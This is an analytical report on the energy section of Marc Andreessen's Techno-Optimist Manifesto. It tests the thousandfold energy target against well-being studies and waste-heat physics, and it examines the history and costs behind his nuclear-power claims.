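# "Energy is life": the energy argument in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

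## What the manifesto says about energy

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay in praise of technology, free markets and economic growth by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He published it on October 16, 2023, on his Substack newsletter and the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It has 5,200 words in 15 parts, according to Jones (2023) in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. In one part, nine short paragraphs headed "Energy", Andreessen proposes using nuclear power to multiply human energy use by a thousand.

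Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape before becoming an investor. He and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, which raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young technology companies. *Marc Andreessen’s Pronuclear Techno-Optimism* (2023), a page by Nucleation Capital, a fund that invests in nuclear startups, put a16z at $35 billion in the month the manifesto came out. The firm raised another $15 billion in January 2026, according to TBPN's *a16z’s $15B Raise, Tim Cook Exit Rumors, Meta Goes Nuclear* (2026). By June 2026, Andreessen also sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event page from the Washington think tank CSIS.

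Andreessen openly wrote the essay as a polemic. Soon after it came out, the writer James Pethokoukis asked him why a busy investor would bother. In the transcript, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen answers that he waits to write until he reaches "a boiling point". He aimed this piece at elites, who set policy and shape the media, because he thinks the wider public already likes technology. The essay therefore offers verdicts and demands, few numbers and, instead of footnotes, a list of "patron saints" to read.

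### Energy and the techno-capital machine

Before discussing energy, Andreessen sets out a theory of growth, which he says can come from more people, more natural resources, or better technology. He argues that technology is the only lasting source, because populations in developed societies are shrinking and resource use has "sharp limits, both real and political". He calls the combination of technology and free markets the techno-capital machine, a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Land, and describes it as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". In his account, specialization and trade lower prices, which leaves buyers with more money to spend. The new demand draws entrepreneurs into making new things, and the cycle starts again. He calls this self-reinforcing growth an "upward spiral".

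He then defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its purpose is to ensure that a law proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technological advances speed up further advances, continues to hold. Andreessen's claim that the machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward" is in some tension with his wish, a few lines later, for people to push it so that it will not stop. In his view, it did stop in the case of energy.

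Andreessen links the machine to energy in a single sentence at the end of this part. He writes that the "cornerstone resources" of the spiral are intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the power to make them real". The next two parts cover intelligence and then energy.

### The Energy section in order

Andreessen begins the section with "Energy is life". He writes that without energy people have darkness, starvation and pain, and that with it they have light, safety and warmth. The next paragraph opens with "We believe energy should be in an upward spiral", whereas a few paragraphs earlier he writes "We believe intelligence is in an upward spiral". He thinks the growth in intelligence is already happening, and he gives causes: more clever people join the world economy, people and machines combine into companies and networks, and artificial intelligence improves. He wants energy to grow too,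 but lists no causes of growth.

Andreessen explains the missing spiral much later, in a part called "The Enemy". He blames the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until its safety is clear. He claims that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". In the same part, he accuses elites of wanting "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death", listing less energy as a harm in itself.

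In the Energy section, Andreessen calls energy "the foundational engine of our civilization". He writes that "the more energy we have, the more people we can have", and that everyone's life can improve with more energy. He says humanity should first raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have", then "increase our energy 1 ...", and finally increase everyone else's by the same factor.

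Andreessen does not say who "we" are. The following paragraph contrasts a smaller developed world with a larger developing one, so he may mean the rich countries or only the United States, where energy use per person is far higher than in most of Europe. The order of the steps is also odd, since everyone first becomes equal, then the rich pull a thousandfold ahead, and then the rest catch up again. He does not say how long that gap would last.

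The steps also multiply to more than a thousand. If "we" use *k* times as much energy per person as the world average, raising everyone to that level multiplies world energy use by *k*. The remaining steps multiply the result by 1,000, for a total of 1,000*k* times present use if the population stays the same. But Andreessen wants the population to grow, and in the next part of the essay he writes that it could "quite easily" reach 50 billion. That is about six times the present number and would raise the total to roughly 6,000*k* times present use.

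Andreessen gives no date, cost or baseline for any of this. The missing date is the most serious gap, because a thousandfold rise over several centuries is a very different proposal from one over a few decades. He also does not mention waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which at this scale would become a physical problem whatever the energy source.

The manifesto also argues that the gap in energy use between rich and poor countries "will close", either through a massive expansion that makes everyone better off or through a massive reduction that makes everyone worse off. This is a weak forecast. The gap might persist, or it might narrow in a way that fits neither option, with poor countries using more energy while rich ones hold their use steady and keep getting richer.

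Andreessen calls nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers today's reactors, a "silver bullet" for "virtually unlimited zero-emissions energy today". He says President Richard Nixon's Project Independence called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and that Americans could build them now, "anytime we decide we want to". He also quotes Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who in 1953 called the atom "a God-given instrument to do the constructive work of mankind". He describes fusion, the joining of light atoms, as a second silver bullet that is still "coming", and he expects the ideas that "effectively outlawed fission" to threaten it too.

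In the last three paragraphs, Andreessen argues that there is "no inherent conflict" between the techno-capital machine and nature. He says Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago, "even without nuclear power". That phrase is puzzling, because the United States has run a large fleet of reactors for decades. He also says the Soviet Union did more harm to its environment than the capitalist United States did, and tells readers to look up the Aral Sea. He concludes that a stagnant society has limited energy and a ruined environment, while an advanced one has "unlimited clean energy for everyone".

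Nuclear power is the only energy source Andreessen recommends. The words solar, wind, battery, coal, oil, natural gas and climate do not appear in the full text, though he counts low emissions as a point in favor of fission. He has named renewables approvingly elsewhere, so their absence here isn't evidence of hostility. Read as an energy plan, however, the manifesto omits the sources that supply most of the world's energy now.

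### The four premises

Taken apart, the case for a thousandfold increase rests on four claims:

1. More energy means more people and better lives.
2. A thousandfold rise in energy use is possible.
3. Nuclear power can supply it cleanly.
4. Energy and intelligence multiply each other.

Andreessen defends his claims about energy unevenly. He asserts the benefits of energy outright and sets no limit on them. He gives no argument that a thousandfold rise in energy is possible, writing only that "we should" bring it about, which assumes that it is. Most of the evidence he offers concerns nuclear power and the environment. In the section after "Energy", called "Abundance", he wants to place energy and intelligence in a "positive feedback loop" and "drive them both to infinity". He expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils once both are "too cheap to meter", a 1954 phrase about future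 electricity. He again says that people should build this loop, but does not describe how it would work.

A reader can agree that electricity transforms a poor household and that reactors are clean without seeing a reason to want a thousand times more energy than Americans use today. Andreessen's target depends on the benefits of energy continuing to grow long after everyone has light, heat and transport. The best candidate for a use that large is machine intelligence, which, according to the fourth claim, can absorb whatever power people generate.

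### Andreessen's other statements on energy

Much of the material in the Energy section came up earlier in a podcast, *The Environment, Capitalism, Technology* (McAfee, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2019). In that October 2019 episode, Andreessen and his colleague Sonal Chokshi interviewed the MIT economist Andrew McAfee about a book on how rich economies have grown while using fewer materials. Andreessen asked whether capitalist or communist systems had done more damage to the environment, and McAfee gave the example of the Soviet whaling fleet, which killed some 200,000 extra whales to meet planning targets. McAfee also praised nuclear power as clean, scalable and steady. Andreessen recalled a line by the designer Buckminster Fuller about eventually making everything with nothing, but added that "maybe I've made this up in my own head". In the manifesto, four years later, he put a version of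 the line in quotation marks and attributed it to Fuller without mentioning that doubt.

The manifesto leaves out McAfee's main point about energy. He told Andreessen that American output and energy use grew almost in step from 1800 to 1970 and then diverged. Total US energy use had been roughly flat since at least the end of the 2008–09 recession, while the economy grew. McAfee was offering to bet that the country would use less energy in total ten years later. The manifesto's two options omit this case of growth without rising energy use, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a better life needs ever more energy. Andreessen could reply that flat energy use is the stagnation he complains about, but the manifesto contains no such reply. Fuller's promise of more from less appears within a few paragraphs of the demand for a thousand times more energy.

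Andreessen's next statement, in *It's Time to Build* (2020), an essay from the first weeks of the pandemic, was far more modest. He proposed to "solve the climate crisis by building". Citing unnamed energy experts, he wrote that "a few thousand new zero-emission nuclear reactors" could replace all the carbon-based electricity generation on the planet, and suggested starting with 10, then 100, then the rest. This plan would clean up the existing supply of electricity without enlarging it. In 2023 he still favored nuclear power, but his goal had changed from replacement to enormous growth.

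In interviews after the manifesto, Andreessen gave some of the reasons it leaves out. He told Pethokoukis that millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other biomass that they burn at home because they lack modern energy. This is the most concrete support he has given for "Energy is life", and it is a strong argument for the first of his three steps. It gives little support to the other two, because a family needs only a small amount of gas or electricity to stop cooking over a wood fire.

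Five days after the manifesto appeared, a16z posted a podcast about it, *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which it reissued on January 1, 2026. According to the transcript in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen called the effective ban on civilian nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s the "single biggest policy mistake of my lifetime". He also linked the ban to the war in Ukraine, reasoning that a world running on nuclear electricity would not be sending Russia money for oil.

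In early 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Andreessen where the power for AI would come from. In the published transcript, a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen listed geothermal, hydroelectric, fission, fusion, solar, wind and big battery packs. He said AI gives companies a reason to develop and deploy them, because they can plan a data center and its power supply together. When asked which source was most underrated, he chose fission. He also repeated the Nixon story, with the date 1971, and said of the obstacles that "energy is just pure choice". The deadline in the manifesto's version of the story is 2000, but he had told Pethokoukis it was 1980.

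He was still making that argument in 2026. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May, he and Rogan discussed how regulation blocks both nuclear plants and data centers, according to the summary in Shortform's *#2501*. A month later, in Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including infrastructure. In Torenberg (2026), *How Radiant and Heron Are Rethinking Power Generation and Delivery*, a conversation a16z posted on May 31, the firm's partners and the founders of a micro-reactor company and a power electronics company discussed why delivering electricity is more of a bottleneck than generating it. This complicates the idea that the country only has to decide to build reactors.

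The firm also has a direct commercial interest in the answer, since it has launched a Machine Age Fund to invest in the physical infrastructure of AI. In *顶尖风投a16z*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing links the fund to a power shortfall, writing that new data centers will need about 44 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while the grid is expected to add roughly 25 gigawatts.

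## Could energy use grow a thousandfold?

Andreessen's target depends on two claims that researchers can check: that people's lives keep improving as they use more energy, and that the planet could bear a thousandfold rise.

### Energy and well-being

Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues ran the broadest test of the first claim. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), they compared energy use per person with nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and sanitation. Their data covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). They counted primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before losses in power plants and engines.

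For each measure, the team looked at the best results countries achieved at a given level of energy use. Eight of the nine measures improved steeply and then leveled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, five of them below 30. Air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ, about what Denmark uses per person.

The US average is 284 GJ per person per year, a constant rate of 9.0 kilowatts, or about what nine small electric heaters use running day and night. The world average is 79 GJ. Jackson's team concluded that this amount, if shared equally, could in principle let everyone reach at least 95 percent of the best results on every measure, as long as nothing else held them back.

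The method tends to give a low threshold because it tracks the best performers. A country that does well on 40 GJ shows only that it can be done, and most countries might need more. Several of the measures also have limits, such as zero infant mortality or 100 percent access to sanitation, so their curves had to flatten somewhere. Andreessen could object that such measures leave out whatever people would do with energy once they are healthy and fed, and he cites the economist Milton Friedman's observation that human wants are infinite. But infinite wants need not require infinite energy. American energy use per person has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, largely through better efficiency, while the country grew much richer.

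Other researchers start from a list of goods and add up the energy needed to provide them. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues did this for 119 countries and got 13 to 18.4 GJ per person per year. Their list includes 15 square meters of floor space per person, a laptop for each household of four, schools, hospitals and at least 5,000 kilometers of travel per person per year. The total is in final energy, the fuel and electricity that reach the user, so it is lower than the primary energy needed for the same life. It assumes the most efficient technology everywhere and almost no consumption beyond the list. When the team relaxed both assumptions, the requirement rose to about 40 GJ.

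McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, instead took the economy as it is. They traced British spending in 2012 through the world's supply chains and found that bare necessities take 89 GJ per person and a "good life" takes 165 GJ. The good-life standard draws on what groups of UK residents considered the least anyone should live on. It includes things that the leaner lists omit, such as government, universities and an occasional meal out. That 165 GJ is still only 58 percent of the American average, though the two figures treat imported goods differently.

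Defenders of high energy use can point out that no rich country uses little energy. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found that countries with output per person above $15,000 use roughly 2 to 15 times the decent-living minimum, and that every country below the minimum has output per person under $6,000. This is a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates of energy needs as a guide to policy.

The reply is much weaker at the high end of the range. Denmark is rich but uses less than half as much energy per person as the United States, and Jackson's team counts it among the ten countries with the best results for the energy they use. Part of the correlation also comes from wealth raising energy use, because richer people buy more flights and bigger houses. *SDG Charter 2025* (2025), from the Indian research institute TERI, cites a 60-country study in which the Human Development Index, a blend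 of health, education and income, reaches a high score of 0.9 at about 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person a year. The link with energy has stayed strong in developing countries and weakened in developed ones. The United States is in the top ten for output per person but ranks 40th in life expectancy, according to Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?* That ranking has many causes besides energy, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that more energy means better lives.

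### The gap between rich and poor countries

Andreessen predicts that the gap in energy use will close, through either a massive rise or a massive cut in production. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025) report in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* that at current rates it will not close within a century. They found that half of all countries use too little energy to give their poorest tenth a decent standard of living, given how unequally their people share it. India, for example, uses 17 GJ of final energy per person and would need about 38. Yet energy use has grown four times as fast in countries that already have enough.

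Andreessen is right that poor countries need far more energy, but the world as a whole needs a smaller increase than he suggests. If everyone on Earth used as much as a Dane, total use would be about 1.6 times today's. Americans would each have to use less than half as much as they do now. Few politicians would propose that, but efficiency could provide part of that cut. *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) models scenarios in which efficiency improvements lower the energy that a decent life requires by 30 to 46 percent by 2040, from 17–35 GJ per person to 9–23 GJ. Electric cars and heat pumps also use less energy than combustion-engine cars and boilers to provide the same travel and heating, so a rich country can cut its energy use without making anyone worse off.

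### Fuel and waste heat

A thousandfold rise in energy use would require enough fuel and a way to shed the heat. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium to supply a thousand times today's energy use for about 25 million years. Deuterium is the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn. By their figures, known uranium resources would last about three days at that rate in today's kind of reactor. Reactors that breed their own fuel, or uranium from seawater, would make the supply last much longer, but fission as practiced now is not the "virtually unlimited" source that Andreessen describes.

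Heat is the harder limit, because a better fuel would not remove it. The energy used for light, motion and computation all ends up as heat. Using uranium, deuterium or coal adds to that heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. The planet can lose the added heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how much warmer. Averaged over day and night and over the whole surface, the Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square meter and sends the same amount back to space. If people add *q* watts per square meter, the outgoing radiation has to grow by a factor of 1 + *q*/238. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature rises by the fourth root of that factor. From today's average of 288 kelvin (K), or about 15 °C:

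warming = 288 × [(1 + *q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Humanity now uses primary energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. A thousandfold rise would make *q* about 40. Then 1 + 40/238 is 1.168, its fourth root is 1.040, and the warming is about 11 K (11 °C).

Balbi and Lingam do not discuss the manifesto. The calculations in the table below are this report's own. They apply Balbi and Lingam's formula to Andreessen's steps, using a world population of 8.2 billion in every row except the last.

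| Energy use | Power (TW) | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| US level for everyone | 74 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Today's × 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 11 |
| US level for everyone × 1,000 | 74,000 | 145 | 36 |
| The same for 50 billion people | 450,000 | 880 | 136 |

Andreessen's first step, raising everyone to the American level, passes this test easily because the waste heat would add only a few hundredths of a degree. His next two steps fail it. Citing earlier research, Balbi and Lingam write that a rapid warming of about 6 K might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, and that 12 K could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 K, plus or minus 10 K, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. A thousand times today's energy use would cause just under 12 K of warming. If everyone used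 a thousand times the US level, the warming would fall within the uncertainty range for water loss. With 50 billion people at that level, humanity would release almost four times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun.

The formula is crude because it treats the planet as a single point with a fixed reflectivity and a fixed greenhouse effect. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with detailed climate simulations for the United States and western Europe at 1.2 watts per square meter. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The formula's assumptions would break down long before warming reached the 136 K in the last row, so that figure is not a forecast and shows only that nobody could live on such a planet.

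### How long a thousandfold rise would take

A quantity that grows at a steady rate *r* multiplies by a thousand in ln(1,000)/*r* years, or about 6.9/*r*. World energy use grew by an average of 2.14 percent a year from 1964 to 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. At that pace, a thousandfold rise would take about 320 years. Andreessen's full program for 50 billion people, which requires about 22,000 times today's energy use, would take about 470 years, so the problems of growth on this scale would arise in the 24th century or later.

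Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could make waste heat a problem much sooner. They put recent growth in AI's power demand at 15 percent a year, a rate that produces a thousandfold rise in about 46 years. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 1,000 years at 1 percent annual growth in energy use, and in 67 years at 15 percent. Their equations start from about 255 K, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K shortens the 67 years to about 62.

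A much bigger weakness of the 67-year figure is that it applies AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use, starting now, although AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15 percent a year, AI would need at least 28 years to grow as large as today's entire energy system. That pushes a thousandfold rise from AI alone to 74 years or more, and boiling to about 90. Both estimates also assume that the growth rate holds throughout. Nachtrieb and Smith keep it constant in their model, but they list several things that could slow it, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of text to train on. Their numbers are best read as showing what 15 percent growth would lead to if nothing stopped it, though something almost certainly would.

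Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, uses this kind of arithmetic to object to the whole outlook. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he said that if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, humanity would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and all of the sun's output a thousand years after that, and would need everything in the observable universe a few thousand years later. "So growth has to end," he concluded. His timing is roughly right. On the figures from Nachtrieb and Smith, 3 percent growth reaches all the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 300 years and the sun's whole output in about 1,000. Becker makes the same point about computer chips in his book *More Everything Forever*, which the political scientist Karpf quotes in *Book Review*. He writes that the fate of Moore's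 Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is "the fate of all exponential trends: they end".

This argument is decisive against Andreessen's wish to drive energy "to infinity" and against a growth machine that "never ends", if that machine needs ever more energy. It is weaker against the thousandfold target, which is finite and only ten doublings away. Becker also assumes that economic growth generally brings growth in energy use. If the economy can grow without it, as the American economy did for years after the 2008–09 recession, then prosperity can keep growing after energy use levels off.

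### Solar power, space and the meaning of "1,000x"

A defender of the target could propose solar power, which adds less heat than nuclear power because the sunlight was arriving anyway. Panels warm the planet mainly by absorbing light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. In the ideal case that Balbi and Lingam describe, with perfectly black panels that turn all the light into power, the added heat is 30 percent of the power produced. A thousand times today's use would then cause about 3.6 K of warming instead of 11 K. Real panels convert much less of the light and so have to cover more ground, which reduces this advantage. The manifesto, however, recommends only fission and fusion. Sunlight also could not power the version with 50 billion people, who would use more than twice as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

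Moving the energy use off the planet would avoid the problem. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI demand keeps growing, and they point to companies that plan to put data centers in orbit, where the machines would shed their heat directly into space. Smith works for Blue Origin, which builds rockets. Andreessen does write that "our descendents will live in the stars" and that people will eventually settle other planets. But he expects the population to reach 50 billion before that, and the Energy section doesn't suggest using the extra energy anywhere but on Earth.

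The remaining defense is that "1,000x" means "much more" and was never a target. The text supports this reading best. The essay is a polemic, it gives no date or baseline for the number, and its aim of driving energy "to infinity" is plainly not an engineering goal. But Andreessen uses the number in two of three ordered steps, which is odd if he only meant "much more." The looser reading does avoid the physical objection. By the same formula, energy use could grow about 80-fold before waste heat warmed the Earth by 1 K, enough for everyone alive to use more than 20 times as much as an American does today.

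## The case for nuclear fission and fusion

Someone would have to build the reactors long before waste heat became a limit. Andreessen thinks this requires only a decision, and his main evidence is the story of Nixon's 1,000 plants.

### Nixon's thousand plants

Nixon launched Project Independence in a televised speech, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, a few weeks into the Arab oil embargo. He asked Americans to turn their thermostats down by at least 6 degrees Fahrenheit and pledged that the country would meet its energy needs from its own resources by 1980. His one request on nuclear power was that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) cut the time needed to bring a plant on line from 10 years to 6. He did not say how many plants should be built. Nuclear power could hardly have been the core of a plan with a 1980 deadline, since a reactor begun the next day on the faster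 schedule would have started up in late 1979.

His other statements from that period do not include the number either. In *Address to the Nation About National Energy Policy* (Nixon, 1973), on November 25, he described "Project Independence 1980" as a series of plans and goals and did not mention nuclear power. The closest match is *Special Message to the Congress on Energy Policy* (Nixon, 1973), from April, seven months before the project had a name. In it, he wrote that the country had 30 nuclear plants and cited an estimate that nuclear power would supply over half of its electricity by 2000, but he set no target for building plants. He also asked Congress to require the government to decide on completed license applications within 18 months.

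The project produced a detailed report in November 1974, after Nixon had resigned. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) says the report called for nuclear power to make up 30 to 40 percent of generating capability within 10 to 15 years and more than half by the next century. Andreessen is therefore right that the government wanted a great deal of nuclear power. But the report's plan for energy independence also depended on high oil prices. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) summarizes the report's finding that with oil at $11 a barrel, and with conservation, domestic supply could match demand in 1985.

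The figure of a thousand plants probably began as a forecast. The forecasting branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) eleven months before Nixon's speech. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) reports that a 1972 AEC forecast put nuclear capacity in 2000 at between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW). Utilities were ordering reactors of about 1 GW each, so that range is equivalent to roughly 800 to 1,500 plants. Later writers sometimes attribute a figure of about 1,200 GW to the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977. The United States had about 98 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000.

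Someone could easily have turned that forecast into a presidential order. Older versions of a popular online encyclopedia's article on Project Independence contained nearly the same sentence as the manifesto, but later versions do not. Andreessen may have found it there, but there is no proof that he did. He has kept telling the story, and in a passage quoted in the June 2026 blog post *Terrifying an entire generation with the illusion of scarcity*, he adds that the plants would have kept the United States out of the Middle East "because we won't need the oil."

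However, oil supplied only 15 to 20 percent of electricity at the time, according to Atomic Insights' *Why did Richard Nixon so strongly endorse nuclear energy in April 1973?* Reactors could have ended oil imports only if Americans had also switched their cars and furnaces to electricity, and nobody in the 1970s sold an electric car that could replace a family sedan.

The forecasters also overestimated demand. Most of them assumed that past growth would continue, and the forecasts of this kind in Lane's table put American energy use in 2000 at an average of 192 quadrillion British thermal units, about twice the actual figure of about 99 quadrillion. A thousand 1 GW reactors running 60 percent of the time, a good rate for an American reactor before the late 1980s, would have generated about 5,300 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 3,800 or so that the whole country generated from all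 sources in 2000. The government began lowering its forecasts almost at once. According to ORNL, the federal laboratory at Oak Ridge, officials cut their low forecast for 2000 from 850 GW to 625 GW in 1975.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

The boom that the forecasters extrapolated rested partly on artificially low prices. In 1963, General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* that General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. They did get their market, as utilities bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The manufacturers moved to designs of up to 1,000 megawatts when they had operating experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less, and the AEC had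 to judge whether the new designs were safe. Its regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600 percent.

Regulation then became slower and stricter. In 1971, a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to weigh environmental damage besides radiation, such as harm from the warm water that plants discharge. Holl and colleagues call the decision a major cause of the licensing backlog, though not the only one. That year, the AEC also learned that the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown might not work as designed, and hearings on the systems lasted a year and a half.

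But orders collapsed in 1974, just as licensing was speeding up. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) draws on the government's industry review for that year, which attributed the collapse to an unexpected drop in electricity demand and to inflation that made it hard for utilities to raise money. By the end of September, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and canceled 9. Meanwhile, the AEC had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months, almost the limit Nixon had asked for, and had issued 13 operating licenses in ten months. No reactor that an American utility ordered after 1973 and before the long pause was finished. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the end of the American nuclear boom, happened in 1979.

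Davis's evidence is strong on why utilities stopped ordering, but it says less about why the plants already under construction became so expensive. Here the argument against regulation is at its best. A quick permit is little help if the rules change while the concrete is going in, and after Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, required changes to equipment and system designs. Delay was especially costly because interest rates were high. If a builder spends a total of *C* in equal yearly amounts over *n* years at interest rate *r*, the bill at the end is:

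*C* × [(1 + *r*)^*n* − 1] / (*rn*)

Stretching construction from 6 years to 10 raises the total cost by 24 percent at 10 percent interest and by 11 percent at 5 percent interest, even with no extra materials or labor. Regulators and central bankers therefore made each other's effects worse, so any fixed split of the blame between them is somewhat arbitrary.

Other countries provide more support for Andreessen. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell over several decades in South Korea while they climbed in the United States, so rising costs are not inherent to the technology. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, argues that if the United States had kept building reactors at the pace of early 1973, they would have almost entirely replaced coal and gas in American electricity by 2000. That is speculative, given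 what happened to demand, but even half as many extra reactors would have spared Americans a lot of coal smoke.

One argument against regulation as the main cause is that the cost of coal plants also rose quickly in the early 1970s. The AEC listed regulatory changes among the reasons for rising nuclear costs, along with late equipment, scarce skilled labor and falling productivity on building sites. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervision. It attributed only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules. The finding on soft costs weakens Andreessen's explanation but doesn't refute it, because some of those costs are regulatory paperwork.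 Most likely, falling demand and high borrowing costs ended the orders, while regulation and poor management made the remaining plants expensive enough to discourage new ones.

### Precaution and the "outlawing" of fission

The history does not fit Andreessen's claim that the Precautionary Principle was invented to stop nuclear power. The principle is usually traced to the West German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, developed in the early 1970s mainly for air pollution. West Germany's 1959 nuclear law had already required "precaution" against damage from reactors, but one of the law's stated purposes was to promote nuclear energy. The English phrase spread in the 1980s, largely through agreements on North Sea pollution, after American utilities had placed their last reactor order of the era in 1978.

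An older, American idea better fits the one he dislikes. By the early 1940s, Walker writes, most scientists had stopped believing that there was a radiation dose below which exposure was harmless. The country's radiation protection committee then replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" to convey that no amount was certifiably safe. Critics of nuclear regulation have long argued that this thinking pushes regulators to chase ever smaller risks at ever greater cost. The idea shaped nuclear rules, but it came from genetics research and predates the civilian nuclear industry.

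Andreessen's phrase "effectively outlawed" also fits the period poorly. The number of operable American reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, as Gielecki and Hewlett show. Some states did restrict new plants. California, for example, has barred them since 1976, pending federal approval of a way to dispose of the waste. But the federal government subsidized new reactors, guaranteeing about $12 billion in loans for two at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. The first entered commercial service on July 31, 2023, eleven weeks before Andreessen published the manifesto.

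He makes a similar slip when he writes that Americans emit less carbon per person than a century ago "even without nuclear power". The comparison is roughly right. Americans emitted about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide each in 2022, slightly less than in 1923, although emissions in the early 1920s swung widely with strikes and recessions. But reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Generating that power from gas instead would have raised 2022 emissions by about 1 tonne per person, and from coal by well over 2 tonnes, which might have erased the decline.

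The early nuclear industry is an awkward example for a free-market manifesto because the government was so involved in it. Andreessen's "God-given instrument" quotation from Thomas Murray is plausible in date and tone. Murray gave what *Time* called a "momentous Chicago speech", and Walker quotes a different passage from a 1953 speech in which Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. In Walker's account, that rivalry drove the early program more than any need for electricity. The government owned the first full-scale reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. Andreessen writes elsewhere in the manifesto that central planning is "doomed to fail", but a presidential program to build 1,000 power plants by a fixed date, had there been one, would have been central planning.

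### What a new reactor costs

The Vogtle reactors in Georgia are the best recent test of whether Americans can build plants "anytime we decide we want to". Georgia decided to build them, and the federal government helped. The two units cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and the second began commercial service in April 2024, about seven years late. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

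Regulation explains some of this. An NRC rule on aircraft impacts led Westinghouse to redesign the building that shields the reactor. But the NRC issued Vogtle's license in February 2012, and most of the overrun came afterward. The builders had started with incomplete drawings, suppliers delivered faulty modules, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The industry had not built a reactor from scratch in decades, so a defender of Andreessen can fairly blame these problems on the long pause. If so, the next plants should be cheaper.

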